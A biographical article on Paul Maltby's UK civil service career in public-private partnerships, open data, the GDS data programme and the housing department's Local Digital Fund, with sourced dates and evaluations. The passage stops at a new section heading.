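# Paul Maltby: his career in UK government data and digital work and at Faculty AI

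## His posts, their dates and his early career

Paul Maltby is a British public service reformer who spent nearly two decades as a civil servant before joining Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for clients, in November 2022. In government he led the work on open data (data that anyone may use, share and build on), then a wider data programme, and finally the housing ministry's digital team. Faculty sells AI to government, so Maltby has worked on modernising the British state first as an official and now as a supplier. In *Paul Maltby*, a 2013 interview for the Guardian, he told Crane that his background was in public service reform and that he was not a tech person.

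### The institutions and the grades

Maltby spent much of his career in the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the civil service. The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, the open data team and the Government Digital Service (GDS), the UK government's central digital team, were all part of it when he worked in them.

The housing department changed its name three times between 2018 and 2024. It was the Department for Communities and Local Government (DCLG) until January 2018, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) until September 2021 and the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities (DLUHC) until July 2024, when it became MHCLG again. Maltby worked there under the first three names.

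In the civil service, "director" is a grade as well as a job title. The four levels of the senior civil service, from lowest to highest, are deputy director (SCS1), director (SCS2), director general (SCS3) and permanent secretary (SCS4), the official in charge of a department.

### The posts

The fullest list of his early jobs is in *Paul Maltby takes on government data lead role* (Marrs, 2015), a news report in the trade magazine Civil Service World. The magazine also interviewed him twice, soon after he took over open data (Chambers, 2013) and after he had left for Faculty (Brecknell, 2023). Documents from his employers are available from 2012. The Cabinet Office's *New Director for Transparency and Open Data announced* (2012) records the start of his open data post, and the Government Digital Service's *What's happening with data* (2015) records his move to GDS. *Paul Maltby to leave Government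 Digital Service* (Hill, 2016) reported his departure. The sources for his time at the housing department are the Department for Communities and Local Government's *DCLG* dataset of March 2017, which is an official list of senior staff, and his own blog post, *Digital in a policy department* (MHCLG Digital, 2019).

| Dates | Organisation | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2003 | Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) | Research fellow; later lists have "head of team" | Marrs |
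| Late 2003 or early 2004, to 2008 | Prime Minister's Strategy Unit | Policy official; deputy director | Marrs; Chambers |
| About 2008 to 2010 | Home Office | Director of strategy | Marrs, who gives no dates |
| 2010 to about the end of 2012 | Leicestershire County Council, on secondment | Programme director for commissioning and academies | Marrs; Crane |
| January 2013 to September 2015 | Cabinet Office | Director for open data, under two successive titles | Cabinet Office; Marrs |
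| September 2015 to December 2016 | GDS | Director of Data | Government Digital Service; Hill |
| By March 2017, to about early 2018 | Housing department | Director, duties unclear | Department for Communities and Local Government |
| About early 2018 to November 2022 | Housing department | Chief Digital Officer | MHCLG Digital; Brecknell |
| From November 2022 | Faculty | Director of AI Transformation in Government | Brecknell |

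### Where the sources disagree

Several of these dates differ from those in The Org's career profile, *Paul Maltby*, which says his GDS post began in January 2015. That date is almost certainly wrong. Stephen Foreshew-Cain, the new head of GDS, introduced Maltby as the leader of its data work on 25 September 2015, and Maltby (2015), in *Our plan for data*, wrote the same day that he was taking on a new role. Foreshew-Cain also explained that Mike Bracken, who had just left government, had been its Chief Data Officer since March, so the data lead role had only just become vacant. Maltby's title was Director of Data, not Chief Data Officer. A year later, Hill and UKAuthority's *Prime figure in the Government’s data initiative set to move on* also gave September 2015 as his starting date.

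The same profile lists two overlapping Cabinet Office directorships, one from January 2013 and the other from June 2013. These look like one job that expanded. According to the speaker's note for his Open Data Institute lecture, *Open data and the Government Data Programme*, Maltby was first Director of Open Data and Transparency, then Director of Open Data and Government Innovation, with added responsibility for data science, data sharing and policy innovation teams.

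His start date at the housing department is less certain. His profile on The Org says he was Chief Digital Officer from January 2017. The department's staff list for March 2017 includes him as an SCS2 director reporting to Helen MacNamara, the director general for housing and planning. His entry doesn't mention digital work, but this proves little because the job descriptions in that part of the list are misaligned with the jobs. The text beside his name seems to describe the housing strategy job in the next row. His own post of March 2019 is better evidence. He wrote that he had started his new role as Chief Digital Officer "just over a year ago", which means early 2018 or a little before. Probably he joined the department at the start of 2017 in another director role and took over digital about a year later, and the profile combines the two jobs. Maltby had championed the publication of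 such staff lists, and told Chambers in 2013 that they helped him find colleagues across Whitehall.

The profile also lists a change of post in September 2021, from Chief Digital Officer at DCLG to Chief Digital Officer at DLUHC. The ministry took its new name that month, but Maltby's job stayed the same. The ministry had stopped being called DCLG more than three years earlier. The profile's heading gives his Faculty title as "Director of Public Services", while the text underneath gives the title in the table, as does a conference biography, Government Transformation's *Paul Maltby*.

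Hill says Maltby worked at "Leicestershire City Council", which does not exist. When the Cabinet Office appointed him, it named Leicestershire County Council, which is separate from Leicester's city council.

### Public-private partnerships at IPPR

IPPR is a London think tank that was close to the Labour government of the early 2000s. Maltby worked there on public-private partnerships, in which organisations outside the state build public assets or deliver public services under contract. The most disputed kind was the private finance initiative (PFI), in which a private consortium raises the money for a school, hospital, prison or road, builds it and usually maintains it, and the public body pays it back over a long contract. The Treasury was keenly pursuing PFI deals when Maltby joined IPPR in 2001.

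In December 2002 IPPR published research on whether PFI gave value for money, with Maltby as its spokesman. Public Finance (2002) reported that official audit bodies had examined only 23 of 378 completed projects, or about 6%. Among the projects examined, results varied by sector. The National Audit Office put the expected saving on one road contract, the M1-A1 link, at 31%, while Audit Scotland found expected savings in single figures on six school projects. Prisons tended to do well and hospitals less so.

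These were the savings the public bodies expected, and Maltby complained that nobody had evidence of what the schemes delivered once they were running. He wanted the government to commission an independent review. He also said ministers should be ready to use alternatives, including other types of partnership, where PFI had poor results. Perman (2002), in *IPPR*, a report for the Guardian, also covered the reaction of Dave Prentis, the leader of the public service union Unison, who went much further than Maltby and saw the research as one more nail in PFI's coffin. Labour's conference had voted that October for a full review of PFI's economics, but the government had not carried it out.

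His main publication from these years is an April 2003 report on public interest companies, which deliver a public service, are legally independent of the state and usually have no shareholders. The best known was Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks, and the government was proposing a version of the model for NHS foundation hospitals. Public Finance's *Be careful how you use public interest firms, warns IPPR* (2003) names Maltby as the report's author and sets out his argument. He welcomed both Network Rail and foundation hospitals. He thought such companies were a real alternative to central state control and to privatisation, provided ministers chose them for their likely results rather than on ideological grounds. But he judged them best suited to fairly low-risk services, and he did not think the model could rescue a business with deeper troubles, such as the nuclear generator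 British Energy. For companies that depend on taxpayers' money, he favoured a prudential borrowing regime, which lets them borrow what they can afford to repay.

The publisher's summary of IPPR's *In the Public Interest?* is slightly more cautious. It presents the companies as a possible way to protect the public interest in contracts and involve local communities, with difficult questions remaining about finance, risk, accountability and governance. Maltby also contributed a chapter on non-profit public-private partnerships to a New Economics Foundation collection on mutual public services, meaning services that their users, staff or communities own. IPPR's *Three Steps Forward Two Steps Back* covers the value for money of PFI, the workforce and accountability. It came out of the programme in which he worked, but the think tank's listing doesn't include authors, so his contribution is uncertain.

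His last known intervention for IPPR, in September 2003, was on the workforce question. When a contractor took over a public service, the law protected the pay and conditions of transferred staff but not those of new recruits, whom the contractor could hire on worse terms to do the same work. The government had already agreed that, for local councils, new staff would get terms that were "no less favourable" overall. Amble (2003) reported in *End two-tier workforce* that IPPR wanted Whitehall to adopt this remedy too. Unions wanted identical terms, while the employers' body, the CBI, held that extending the protection would harm productivity. Maltby, who supported partnerships, argued that savings made at the expense of low-paid workers would lose the policy its public backing, and that further delay could put private involvement in public services at risk.

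Sources differ on his job title at IPPR. Marrs and The Org both list him as head of the public-private partnerships team from 2001 to 2003, but Public Finance called him a research fellow in December 2002 and April 2003. He may have led a small team as a research fellow, or have become its head only late in that period.

### The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit

Maltby then became a civil servant in the unit that worked on longer-term policy for Tony Blair. Marrs and Brecknell date his time there from 2003 to 2008, while Chambers has him arriving in 2004. He was still speaking for IPPR on 9 September 2003, and in March 2019 he wrote that he had joined the civil service 15 years before, so he must have moved in late 2003 or early 2004. Crane's interview has him in the unit "from 2006-7", which is more likely the date of a project he remembered than the date he started. Marrs calls him deputy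 director of the unit for all five years. Deputy director is a grade that several people in the unit probably held, and Maltby may well have started lower, since he had been a research fellow at a think tank and recalls that he began as "a policy official".

His subjects included anti-social behaviour, which Blair had made a priority, and police reform. He was also in the unit at the time of the Power of Information Review, a study of how people could make better use of public information, and he later called that moment year zero for the open data movement. He told Crane that in about 2003 he also played a small part in the early development of personal budgets in social care, which let older people choose their own care instead of receiving a service the council had arranged. It is not clear whether he did this at IPPR or in the Strategy Unit.

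In 2023 he told Brecknell that the unit had been exhilarating. He had dealt with the prime minister and the cabinet secretary, and had time to ask what the government was trying to do and how. But he also thought the unit had considerable flaws. On police reform the team wrote "many fabulous slide packs", but people asked less often who was doing what. Even if a prime minister recommended something forcefully, it would take years and many processes to reach the officer on the street. He had raised a similar objection to PFI in 2002, that nobody was looking at what happened after the contract.

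Still, he said policing had improved enormously in 20 years, even in routine matters such as which response vehicles go to which crimes, and this gave him some hope for slow reform. He offered no measure of the improvement and did not trace it to the Strategy Unit. To close the gap between policy and delivery, he proposed digital teams, in which policy officials, designers and engineers work together from the start. By 2023 he had spent years building such teams, so his diagnosis is partly a case for his own later profession, although he was also criticising work in which he had taken part.

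### The Home Office and Leicestershire

Very little is on record about Maltby's time at the Home Office. Marrs and Government Transformation both list him as director of strategy there, and since the post falls between the Strategy Unit and Leicestershire, he must have held it between 2008 and 2010. According to the Home Office's *Senior staff dataset* of October 2010, the director ran a strategic policy team that advised the department on strategy, drew up its forward vision, lent people to high-priority projects and worked with other departments. The Home Office withheld the name of the person then in the post, and Maltby had probably left by that time. He does not discuss his work there in any of his interviews.

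When Maltby left GDS in 2016, the Cabinet Office explained that his loan from the Home Office was ending. He had therefore formally remained a Home Office official long after his job there ended, while he ran open data and data policy for the Cabinet Office.

He went to Leicestershire County Council on secondment in 2010, after the Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition took office. The cabinet secretary, Gus O'Donnell, was urging civil servants to get experience outside Whitehall, and ministers wanted to move power towards local areas. Maltby's job covered two of the main reforms of the day, academies (state-funded schools outside council control) and commissioning across public services (where several public bodies plan and buy services jointly).

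In the two interviews where he discussed the council, Maltby described how it felt to work there, but not what his programmes changed for Leicestershire's schools or services. He told Crane that the council gave him room to get on with practical reforms, without the policy writing by committee he knew from Whitehall, and that it was leaner than most central departments. Ten years later he told Brecknell that he would never forget his time in local government, mostly because of the work he and his colleagues had done, but also because of how odd central government looked from there. He had also learned that whenever Whitehall invites councils to bid for money, the bidding itself uses up some of their resources, and he applied that lesson when he later ran a fund for councils at the housing department. The Cabinet Office announced his return to Whitehall on 13 December 2012, and he started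 work on open data the following month.

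## Open data and the government data programme, 2013 to 2016

### The open data post

Maltby took over the open data programme in January 2013. Tim Kelsey had set up the transparency team in 2011, and since then departments had put more than 9,000 datasets on data.gov.uk, the government's open data site. Maltby had 21 staff. He told Chambers in April 2013 that the job was to promote open data, help departments publish it and deal with the people who asked for it. Anyone could request a dataset through the site, and a panel of outside users decided whether to make a business case for its release.

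Some requests were easy to meet. In *Open data*, an article in Civil Service Quarterly, Maltby (2014) described a surfer who could not use Tregantle beach during firing practice. The team helped the Ministry of Defence publish the firing times. The article also cited outside analysts who had studied NHS prescribing data and found potential savings of £200 million if certain GPs switched to generic statins.

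Data that earned money for its owner was much harder to open up. In June 2013 Maltby reported to the Transparency Board (2013), a group of ministers, officials and outside experts, on the Postcode Address File, which Royal Mail owned and charged for. Royal Mail had agreed to let charities use it free and to give very small businesses a free year. Looser terms for paying customers were to come after a later review. The board thought this was a step forward but not enough to help growth or innovation. Three years later Maltby was still hoping for an open register of addresses.

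The Civil Service's *Open data the revolution is here* (2016) reported that the site had more than 27,000 datasets by April 2016, and that the World Wide Web Foundation had just ranked the UK first in its Open Data Barometer for the third year running. There is less evidence of how much people used the data. Maltby told Chambers that he did not know how many of the 300 or so apps listed on data.gov.uk had made a profit, and he wrote in his 2014 article that civil servants who used the data in their own work were still rare.

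### The G8 Charter and the Open Government Partnership

The UK held the G8 presidency in 2013. Promoting open data abroad was the biggest challenge Maltby named to Crane (2013), in *I've had to unfollow civil servants who tweet only about meetings*, and a G8 agreement was one of his central aims. G8 leaders signed an Open Data Charter in Northern Ireland on 18 June. Its five principles were that governments should publish data by default, improve its quality and quantity, make it usable by everyone, release it to improve governance and release it to encourage innovation. The leaders also chose 14 areas in which to publish data, including health, transport and crime, and promised national action plans by October, according to the Cabinet Office's *G8 commitment puts open data on the global agenda for growth* (2013).

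Maltby directed open data at the time, but Sue Bateman, another Cabinet Office official, briefed the Transparency Board on the charter six days before the signing. It is fair to credit him with leading the team responsible, but it is unknown whether he drafted or negotiated any of the charter himself.

The Conversation's *Can the G8 Open Data Charter deliver real transparency* argued that the charter was rather vague about releasing data to improve governance, which made it easier for Russia to accept. Russia wanted the economic benefits of open data but was uncomfortable with the stress on accountability in the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments publish plans for greater openness. When University of Toronto researchers checked whether G8 members had kept the commitment, they gave the UK and Russia full marks and the United States, Germany and Canada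 partial marks. Since Russia scored higher than the United States, the assessment was probably not a demanding test of open government.

The UK was lead co-chair of the Open Government Partnership and hosted its summit in London that autumn. Ollie Buckley, also of the Cabinet Office, presented the summit plans to the board. Civil society groups worked on the British national plan, which the Cabinet Office published as *Open Government Partnership UK National Action Plan 2013 to 2015*. In a statement in the plan, they praised the openness of Maltby's Transparency Team and endorsed the commitment on beneficial ownership (revealing who really controls companies). They had hoped for stronger commitments in several areas, and many disagreed with the government on freedom of information and lobbying.

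### Policy Lab

In July 2013 Maltby became joint director of the Cabinet Office's Innovation Group, with Helen Stephenson. He remained responsible for open data and took on open policy making, which meant bringing outside experts and the people who deliver a policy into the work early. He told Chambers that he wanted departments to try ideas on a small scale and spread the ones that worked.

Policy Lab grew out of this work. In October 2013 the civil service promised to fund a team that would apply design methods and ethnography, the close observation of people's daily lives, to policy problems. Hannah Rutter, who worked on open policy making, had approval and funding by December. In *Policy Lab*, Rutter (2015) recalled that she wrote the job description for the lab's head, and that the heads of policy in each department took a risk by sponsoring the lab. It opened on 1 April 2014 under Andrea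 Siodmok, a former chief design officer at the Design Council (Design Council, *UK Cabinet Office launches new policy design lab*, 2014). The biography for Maltby's Open Data Institute lecture lists Policy Lab among the teams he led. He was therefore the director above it, but Siodmok ran it day to day, and Rutter's account of its origins does not mention him.

In a project on health and employment, Policy Lab's data scientists found that people who had been in a job for a shorter time were more likely to move onto sickness benefits. The ethnographers then found that this was because loyalty and the relationship with a line manager often decided whether someone stayed. Patients, GPs and employers helped design a new service around a health and work coach, and local areas tried out parts of it.

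*Applying Design Approaches to Policy Making* (Kimbell, 2015) describes a year Kimbell spent in the Lab as an academic fellow. The Lab had the equivalent of 2.4 full-time staff and £360,000 a year. One senior adviser told her that "Departments hated the old Prime Minister's Strategy Unit", where Maltby had once worked, because it told them the answer, while the Lab helped them explore the question. Kimbell could not yet show that the Lab had led to better policies or substantial savings, and only one project was close to becoming a service at scale.

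At the Lab's first open event, a permanent secretary said they would shut it down if it did not work within a year. The Lab survived. Siodmok wrote for Policy Lab (2018) that by March 2018 it had ten staff and had worked on more than 40 projects with 15 departments.

### The data programme at GDS

Maltby moved to GDS as Director of Data in September 2015, after Mike Bracken had left government and given up the title of Chief Data Officer. He set out four aims for the new Government Data Programme: to make better and cheaper decisions in government through data science, to build a new generation of digital services on shared data, to boost the economy through better open data, and to earn public trust, which would depend on a clear account of what government should and should not do with these tools.

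The work had three strands. The first was better use of data, which covered open data and data science. The second was data infrastructure, meaning the lists and connections that services rely on. The third was policy and governance, which covered the rules and a network of senior officials to push the work forward in their own departments.

Maltby had little power to give orders. When Foreshew-Cain announced Maltby's appointment for the Government Digital Service (GDS), he promised that GDS would not build a "data empire" and that departments would keep managing their own data. Maltby therefore depended on persuasion, helped by a ministerial committee and a steering group of outsiders and officials under the National Statistician. The November 2015 spending review gave GDS £450 million, but that money also had to pay for new computers across Whitehall and shared services such as online payments.

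### Registers

Departments need many of the same basic lists, and each tended to keep its own. In spring 2016, Maltby said in UKAuthority's *Paul Maltby, data director at GDS* that central government had 14 lists of countries. A register was meant to replace such duplicates with a single authoritative list that one named body kept up to date. The Foreign Office released the first register, for countries. Other services could read it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer system request data from another, so they no longer had to maintain their own copies. The government's petitions site used the register to fill the menu where people choose the country they live in. Entries had start and end dates, and the keeper added new entries without overwriting old ones, so users could see how a list had changed.

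Paul Downey of the Government Digital Service (GDS) had done early work on the idea before Maltby arrived. Maltby's task was to get departments to adopt it. GDS's *Making data a public asset through infrastructure* (2015) said registers would hold only facts that many organisations needed, such as food hygiene ratings, and not the casework behind them.

Even a list of countries could cause trouble. Paul Clarke, who had long experience of government data projects, asked in *Registering a concern* whether it should include Palestine. He liked the plan to start small, but he had seen many attempts at a single definitive list fail. Maltby and the Foreign Office soon found they needed a second register, for territories. Maltby expected registers of councils, companies and schools within months, and talked of a design authority to oversee them.

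Progress was slower than that. In November 2017, almost a year after Maltby left, Willison (2017) counted 17 registers ready for use and 45 in progress in *7th November 2017*. When GDS closed the service on 15 March 2021, it was still an alpha, an early trial version, and held 51 datasets, according to UKAuthority's *GDS terminates two data services*. The home page advertised "data you can trust", but Democracy Club (2021), which builds online tools for voters, complained that a council had been missing from one register for almost two years, with no obvious way to report the mistake.

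Ellie Ashman, who managed the product for a couple of years, gives the most useful explanation in *Approaching a National Data Library*. According to Ashman, people across government liked registers but had little reason to switch. Many teams relied on a spreadsheet from one person they had never met, and it worked well enough. Switching meant rebuilding part of a working service, and GDS could not promise that registers would outlast the next spending review. Maltby isn't responsible for everything that happened in the four years after he left, but he had launched a programme that relied on departments choosing to join. Ashman's account suggests that this, together with short-term funding, was its main weakness.

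The problem remained in 2026, when the data.gov.uk entry for the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Local Authority Eng Register*, the list of English councils, had no data attached. That September, the Office of the Chief Data Officer's *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (2026) described a small team that had spent the past year working out which foundational data public services need.

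### Data science and the Commons committee

The data science work began before the GDS programme. Maltby's Innovation Group, GDS and the Government Office for Science set up a joint team, and about 30 data scientists from across government met for the first time in February 2014. Maltby and Bateman described this work in Civil Service Quarterly's *Issue 13* (2017). The team chose to do demonstration projects, such as a tool that ranked possible sites for new schools, before writing strategy papers. Some things failed, including lunchtime coding clubs that were popular but not very useful, and some established analysts accused data science of "trying to pretend it invented maths".

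Maltby explained the programme to MPs on 1 December 2015, in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) for an inquiry into big data. He said that about 100 analysts outside secret work could use data science techniques. He first put the total number of analysts across government at 7,000, but when an MP queried the figure, he said it was perhaps 2,000 and that he did not know the exact number. He would not set a training target beyond "more and faster". He thought every government analyst could in principle use programming languages such as Python and R, but that for some the training might not be worth the time. Many analysts' work computers could not run the tools, which was a more basic obstacle.

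Maltby said the government had little trouble hiring people early in their careers and had just recruited 31, but that "affording people later in their career is somewhat difficult". Some GDS data scientists had already left for other jobs. Computing put the pay problem more strongly in *Government can't afford experienced data scientists, says GDS director of data*, though Maltby had told the MPs that pay was not the biggest barrier at the time. The committee found that the government was not addressing big data skills strategically, and called for more training in departments.

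The MPs also asked about data sharing. Maltby said the government had concentrated on open data in the previous parliament and now had to sort out the data that it should not publish but that more than one service could use. He did not want all data to be shared everywhere. Asked about Estonia, where each citizen has one number that links all state services, he pointed out that Parliament had rejected a national identity card. He had no plans for a register of people. GOV.UK Verify, the British scheme, let people choose a private company to confirm their identity, so it needed no central database.

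Maltby said less about ethics. He told the committee that these were powerful tools and that policy work had to accompany them, but he thought the best way to explain data science was to start using it. Hetan Shah, the director of the Royal Statistical Society, gave most of the evidence on privacy and safeguards.

By spring 2016, Maltby's estimate of the number of data scientists had risen to between 120 and 150. About 20 people were then going through the Data Science Accelerator, a training scheme that gave analysts a mentor, time to work on a real project and, early on, a laptop free of the usual restrictions. In January 2017 he and Bateman put the number of data scientists at more than 350. This total can't be compared with his earlier estimates to measure growth, because it covered the whole public sector and included people whose skills the team had only just discovered.

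### The Data Science Ethical Framework

The programme's main answer on ethics was a short guide for civil servants, with a checklist, organised around six principles. The Government Digital Service's *Updating the Data Science Ethical Framework* (2017) lists them:

- Begin with what users need and how the public would benefit.
- Choose the data and tools that intrude least on people.
- Make sure the models are sound.
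- Consider how the public is likely to see the project.
- Work in the open, and answer for the results, as far as the project allows.
- Protect the data.

Cat Drew, a colleague of Maltby's, presented the framework to the Data Steering Group (2015) that November, and the group adopted it as version 1.0. Maltby, the director responsible for the programme, presented its forward plan at the same meeting, but there is no sign that he wrote the framework. GDS had worked on it for 18 months with the Office for National Statistics and others. They held meetings with academics, companies and civil society groups, and the polling company Ipsos MORI ran public workshops and a survey. Policy Lab's *Data Dilemmas* (2016) reported that people tended to judge each project separately. They first asked whether the problem was worth solving, then weighed the benefit against the risks. The minister, Matt Hancock,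 launched the framework on 19 May 2016.

Two months later Roger Clarke (2016), in *The Inadequacies of the UK Cabinet Office's Data Science Ethical Framework*, wrote that the framework was so weak that it seemed designed to give projects "a veneer of respectability". Clarke, a privacy consultant in Australia, objected above all that it never required officials to weigh the benefits against the harms and decide whether to go ahead. The principles doubled as steps in a process, and public perceptions came fourth, after a team would have made many of its design decisions. He also found legal errors. Under the framework, officials should try to let people see their own data, but the Data Protection Act gave people a right to see it. He thought it seriously misleading to suggest that the checklist could form the basis of a privacy impact assessment, the established method for checking a project's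 risks to personal data.

Clarke was wrong to suspect that the drafters had not consulted the public, since the workshops had taken place. His main objection is harder to answer. The guide's stated purpose was to give civil servants "the confidence to innovate with data", so it was unlikely to stop many projects.

Essex County Council used the checklist on a prototype that would predict where people were at high risk of domestic abuse. Staff discussed whether they would be labelling people who had not suffered abuse, and they added other sources because a single dataset might be skewed. By then, GDS was revising the framework with academics and government data scientists. According to the Cabinet Office's *Data Science Ethical Framework* (2016) page, a new Data Ethics Framework replaced it in June 2018, 18 months after Maltby left.

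### Sharing personal data

Legislation on data sharing took up much of Maltby's last year at GDS. A consultation, *Better use of data in government*, ran from the end of February to 22 April 2016 and proposed new, tightly managed ways for public bodies to share personal data. A practical argument for this was Shah's evidence to the Commons committee that the Office for National Statistics could not easily get data from the tax and benefits departments, although its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and Ireland had broad rights of access.

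People worried that personal information would spread well beyond the office that collected it. An earlier witness had warned the committee that combining datasets makes it harder to keep people anonymous. Shah supported more sharing but wanted penalties for misuse. He said the public trusted every institution less with their data than in general. He thought care.data, a scheme to share health data, had missed chances to learn from safer projects.

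Maltby's answer, in his UKAuthority interview, was partly technical. He said people used to think of data sharing as handing over a whole dataset, but an API let one department query another's data without taking the rest. He also wanted the law to make clear what was acceptable, said that civil society groups had helped to form the proposals, and agreed that personal data should not be shared "willy nilly". The technical point is sound, because copying less data leaves less to lose or misuse, but it does not settle who may ask about whom, or for what purpose. On those questions the public would have to rely on the law and its enforcers.

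The proposals went into the Digital Economy Bill, and Maltby worked on its data-sharing clauses. Parliament passed the bill as the Digital Economy Act 2017 after he had left.

### His departure

On 11 October 2016, the day the bill reached its committee stage in the Commons, Hill reported that Maltby would leave GDS at the end of the year. The Cabinet Office said he was leaving because his Home Office loan was ending. It did not say why the loan had not been extended or where he was going next.

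Hill expected others to see the news as a further sign of trouble at GDS. Foreshew-Cain had left suddenly that summer, and Janet Hughes, who ran Verify, had followed a few weeks later. Foreshew-Cain had named Hughes and Maltby among the leaders who could finish the job without him. Hill thought the loss would be a blow to Kevin Cunnington, the new chief executive.

Maltby said he was proud of the UK's work on open data. He said only that GDS had "begun the hard work" on data infrastructure and data science. Shah called him a motivated champion of data and credited him with helping to develop the bill's clauses on access for the Office for National Statistics. Matthew Trimming, founder of the consultancy META, was less enthusiastic and thought Cunnington now had a chance to "refocus, simplify and strengthen" the data work. He thought Maltby's successor would need both the authority to refine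 the strategy and the staff to help departments carry it out.

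## Chief Digital Officer at the housing department

### A department with few online services

Maltby took over digital work at the housing department around early 2018. Government digital teams had spent most of a decade on transactional services, which members of the public use to apply for, pay for or register something, but the housing department had very few of these. In MHCLG Digital's *High digital ambitions for our policy department* (June 2018), Maltby explained that the department's staff mostly made policy and looked after systems such as planning, while councils, the housing agency Homes England and private companies did the delivery. He wanted the department to become "Whitehall's leading digital policy department".

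The autumn 2017 budget had made housing the government's main domestic priority, and the department was growing. Maltby told Brecknell that he built the digital team from scratch. He thought the troubles at GDS had helped him, because they spread skills that had been too concentrated at the centre.

His directorate was responsible for office technology, support for councils, and housing and planning data. He put office technology first. Staff often complained about the old system and were still emailing tracked changes to each other and carrying bundles of paper. According to a parliamentary answer by the minister Jake Berry, *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2019), the directorate also had a design team for the department's own products and checked technology projects against GDS and Cabinet Office standards.

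Little public evidence shows how well the office upgrade went. Maltby told Brecknell about buying laptops for new recruits, though he didn't say which post he held at the time. He had to write a business case, which took a very long time and came back with a comment that he had not worked through the counterfactuals. He blamed a system that encouraged bright junior officials to make clever comments when somebody just needed a laptop.

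### The Local Digital Declaration

Maltby thought councils had changed more slowly than central government, although some of their staff were already working in new ways. He wanted to find those people, draw attention to them and make change cheaper for each council. He was trying out ideas with GDS when a reshuffle made Rishi Sunak, later prime minister, the minister for local government. By Maltby's account, Sunak was curious and well informed about technology, and asked what could be done. This led to the Local Digital Declaration and the Local Digital Fund, with Sunak giving money and political backing to work that officials had already begun.

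The department would normally have written a white paper, consulted on it and then invited bids for money. In his March 2019 post for MHCLG Digital, Maltby said there was nothing particularly wrong with that, but it would probably have missed the momentum among council staff. Instead, policy officials and digital staff formed one team and wrote the Declaration with more than a hundred collaborators. MHCLG's *Government injects £7.5 million into council digital agenda* (2018) records that Sunak launched it on 4 July 2018 at the Local Government Association's annual conference, with 45 other organisations as co-publishers.

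The slogan was "fix the plumbing", which meant replacing the inflexible systems behind council services with modern parts that councils could share and reuse. Each council that signed had to promise at least one project of its own. A year later 169 councils had signed, according to MHCLG Digital's *One year of fixing the plumbing* (2019). Some had promised only to make their websites more accessible. The Greater London Authority had helped set up the London Office of Technology and Innovation, a joint body backed by 15 boroughs. The department had also trained more than 500 staff from 52 councils in digital methods, and more than 70 senior council figures in digital leadership.

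Linda O'Halloran ran the programme day to day until mid-2019 as head of the Local Digital Collaboration Unit. Her colleagues gave her much of the credit for its first year.

### The Local Digital Fund

Sunak had promised up to £7.5 million over two years for skills and shared solutions, and the fund opened on 24 September 2018. Only groups of councils could bid, each with a lead council and at least two partners. Projects followed the GDS stages: discovery (researching the problem), alpha (trying out prototypes) and beta (building a version for real users). The first round drew 389 expressions of interest and 77 full applications, from which the department chose 16 projects.

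Funding rounds opened about every six months. MHCLG Digital's *Creating a more flexible funding model for the Local Digital Fund* (2021) describes how this led some teams to rush their work to meet the next deadline, while others finished months early and lost people as they waited. Bidding also took a lot of time, as Maltby knew from Leicestershire. Councils spent about 30 hours on an average application.

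The department responded with continuous funding. A team that finished one stage could propose the next and defend its proposal in an interview, without waiting for a funding round to open. The team and its contact in the department agreed in advance what counted as progress. Four projects had used this route by February 2021, and the department eventually distributed almost half of the money this way. The figures below come from the full evaluation report, MHCLG's *Local Digital programme* (2026).

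| Funding route | Financial year | Grants (£m) | Project stages funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2018/19 | 1.3 | 16 |
| Rounds 2 to 4 | 2019/20 | 2.5 | 19 |
| Covid-19 challenge | 2020/21 | 0.8 | 13 |
| Round 5 | 2021/22 | 2.3 | 9 |
| Round 6 | 2022/23 | 2.0 | 17 |
| Continuous funding | 2020/21 to 2022/23 | 7.9 | 39 |

In all, the fund awarded £16.7 million to 61 projects. Grants in the first two financial years came to £3.8 million, about half of what Sunak had offered, though his offer also had to cover skills development.

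### What the fund achieved

In April 2023, the department commissioned an independent evaluation from the companies PUBLIC and Daintta and the professional society Socitm, and it published the results in June 2026. MHCLG's *Local Digital programme evaluation* (2026) reports that 19 of the 61 projects had produced something that a council used, and 15 of those products were still in use in January 2025. Only seven had spread beyond the councils that first received the money. The evaluators rated the fund "Poor" value for money, with a benefit-cost ratio of 0.49, or 49p of benefit for every pound of cost. They estimated savings of £17 million, roughly the same as the grants, but the department had also spent £3.9 million running the fund, and councils had put in a lot of staff time that the grants did not cover.

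The most successful project was LocalGov Drupal, free software for running council websites. No English council used it in 2021, but by July 2024 it had 14% of the market. A cooperative run by councils maintains it, but most other projects had no such owner. One council official, who liked a product but could not make the case for it, asked, "Who do I phone on a Friday when it goes down?" Councils did not want to become software suppliers, and few had the developers to maintain open-source code.

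The fund also did less of the basic technical work, or "plumbing", than its slogan promised. Councils bid for help with their own priorities, and only two of the 61 projects were about data standards, the common formats that let different systems exchange information. Maltby had told UKAuthority in 2018 that standards had to come from councils' experience of building services, and that he did not want to dictate them "from hundreds of miles away". According to the evaluation, however, council teams that wrote standards found that other councils and suppliers had little reason to adopt them unless central government endorsed them. GDS registers had run into much the same difficulty.

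Maltby told Brecknell that the move to flexible funding had "good results". Councils preferred it, and it dealt with the stop-start problem, but it could not resolve who would own a product once the grant ended.

The rating warrants some caution because the evaluators had no baseline data, relied mostly on councils' own estimates for savings, and knew of no comparable scheme against which to judge the success rate. Seven projects were still in development. Twenty had stopped after discovery, but 12 of those came from the last round, in spring 2023, after which the department closed the fund, leaving no money to continue them. Councils told the evaluators that they had learned from working together, although they rarely ran further joint projects afterwards.

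Local Digital's cyber security grants, which began in 2021 while Maltby was still in charge, did much better. The department gave £19.9 million to 192 councils, each with a plan of specific repairs, and by January 2025 the councils had reduced 83% of the risk in those plans. The evaluators estimated a benefit-cost ratio of 2.2 by modelling the losses from future attacks. They thought the narrower aim and clear plans explained much of the difference.

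The department has since changed its approach. In April 2025 Local Digital became part of a new directorate for AI and analytics. Its director, Tom Smith, set out the priorities in *Local Digital's next steps with Tom Smith* (2025): data standards, easier movement of data, work with suppliers and wider use of common tools.

### Planning data and software

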